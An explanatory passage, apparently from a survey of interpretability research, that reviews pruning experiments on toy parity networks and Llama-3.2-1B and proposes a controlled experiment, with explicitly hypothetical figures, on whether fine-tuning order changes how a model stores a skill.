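If skills are spread over shared neurons, it should be hard to prune a general network down to a specialist. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that judged whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones in certain positions. Six simple skills covered three positions each. Two composite skills each combined three of the simple ones and shared none.

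Michaud and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much deleting each one affected the first composite skill, then deleted the least important. They stopped while brief retraining could still restore that skill to 98% accuracy. Often, brief retraining could also partly restore the second composite skill, which they had been trying to remove. In other networks of the same design but with different random seeds, pruning did remove it, so testing only one network could have led to either conclusion.

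The second skill probably didn't return through new learning. In a harder version of the task, none of 40 networks that practised only a composite skill learned it within two billion examples, whereas 27 of 40 that also practised the simple skills did. Still, only the simple skills may have survived in the remaining neurons, and these may have let the network relearn the composite one quickly.

To make the skills easier to separate, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the first composite skill, with a penalty on the weights. They minimised

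error + λ Σ ‖w_g‖

where w_g is the list of all the weights into and out of one neuron, ‖w_g‖ is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Four weights of size 1 cost 4 if they belong to four neurons, but only √4 = 2 if they all belong to one. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in a few neurons and emptying the rest.

After 10,000 steps of this training, the networks tolerated more pruning, and the second skill did not return at any sparsity. However, those steps included no practice of the second skill, so ordinary forgetting may partly explain why it did not return. Running the same training without the penalty would show how much forgetting contributed.

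Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. Deleting the components with the lowest estimated importance worked better at first than deleting random ones, but the two methods did about equally well after retraining. With half the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions removed, the two methods' prediction errors after 5,365 steps were about 1.300 and 1.301. They take this to suggest that the model has no separate group of neurons for Python.

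The importance estimates may be part of the reason. Their correlation with the measured effect of a deletion was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the ranking of those dimensions was little better than random. The result also doesn't contradict the capability region that Kum and colleagues found for code. Kum and colleagues selected individual weights, a much finer choice than whole neurons, and tested the models without retraining. Michaud and colleagues did not check whether their Python models had lost other skills.

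### A fair comparison of two training histories

To test whether fine-tuning history affects how a model stores a skill, researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model. The skill would be an invented one, such as translating into a made-up code, so that pretraining can't have taught it. Version A learns the code and then general instructions. Version B learns them in the reverse order, with the same data, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. Version N never learns the code and trains on unrelated text instead.

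The researchers train each version five times because results can depend on the seed. Before any damage, A and B should match in accuracy and in the probability they assign to correct answers, since a model that assigns correct answers only slightly more probability than wrong ones will fail after less damage.

The researchers then search for the most important weights for the code in A and in B. They delete each of these regions from both versions, at several sizes, and compare the results with matched controls. Hypothetical averages for one size, with each version losing its own region, might be:

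| Version | Undamaged | Control weights deleted | Region deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: code first | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| B: code last | 80% | 75% | 21% |
| N: never learned the code | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Deleting the region lowers A's score by 24 points more than the control does, and B's by 54 points more, a difference of 30. If this extra loss has a standard deviation of 6 points across the five seeds, the standard error of the difference is √(6²/5 + 6²/5), or about 4 points, so the order of training clearly mattered. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error is about 16, and the difference could easily be chance. Testing one model on thousands of questions would not help, because it would only measure that model more precisely.

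Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| A and B lose about the same at every size | History made no detectable difference to this kind of damage, though the models may still store the skill differently |
| B loses more with either region, but not with the controls | B depends more heavily on these weights |
| Each version loses most when its own region goes | The two orders led the models to rely on different weights |
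| B loses more with the controls too, by a similar amount | B is more fragile in general |
| B's region harms A more than A's own region does | The search probably missed important weights in A |
| The more robust version changes as the damage grows | Neither version is more robust overall |

Adding random noise to all the weights would be a useful further test of general fragility, because it requires no search for a region.

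To test whether the skill survived the damage, the researchers could delete the same regions from N and retrain all three versions on the code. If A and B learn it faster than N, something useful for the skill remained in their weights. If they are no faster, the damage may have erased the skill, or A and B may have become slower at learning anything. Teaching all three a second invented code would help separate these explanations. Slow relearning would suggest erasure only if A and B learned the second code as fast as N.

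Version B also learned the code more recently, and that alone could explain a difference between the versions. To test this, the researchers could train A and B further on the same mixture of both datasets, then repeat the damage. If the difference remained, that would be evidence that the earlier training order had a lasting effect on the weights. If it disappeared, recency would be the more likely cause.
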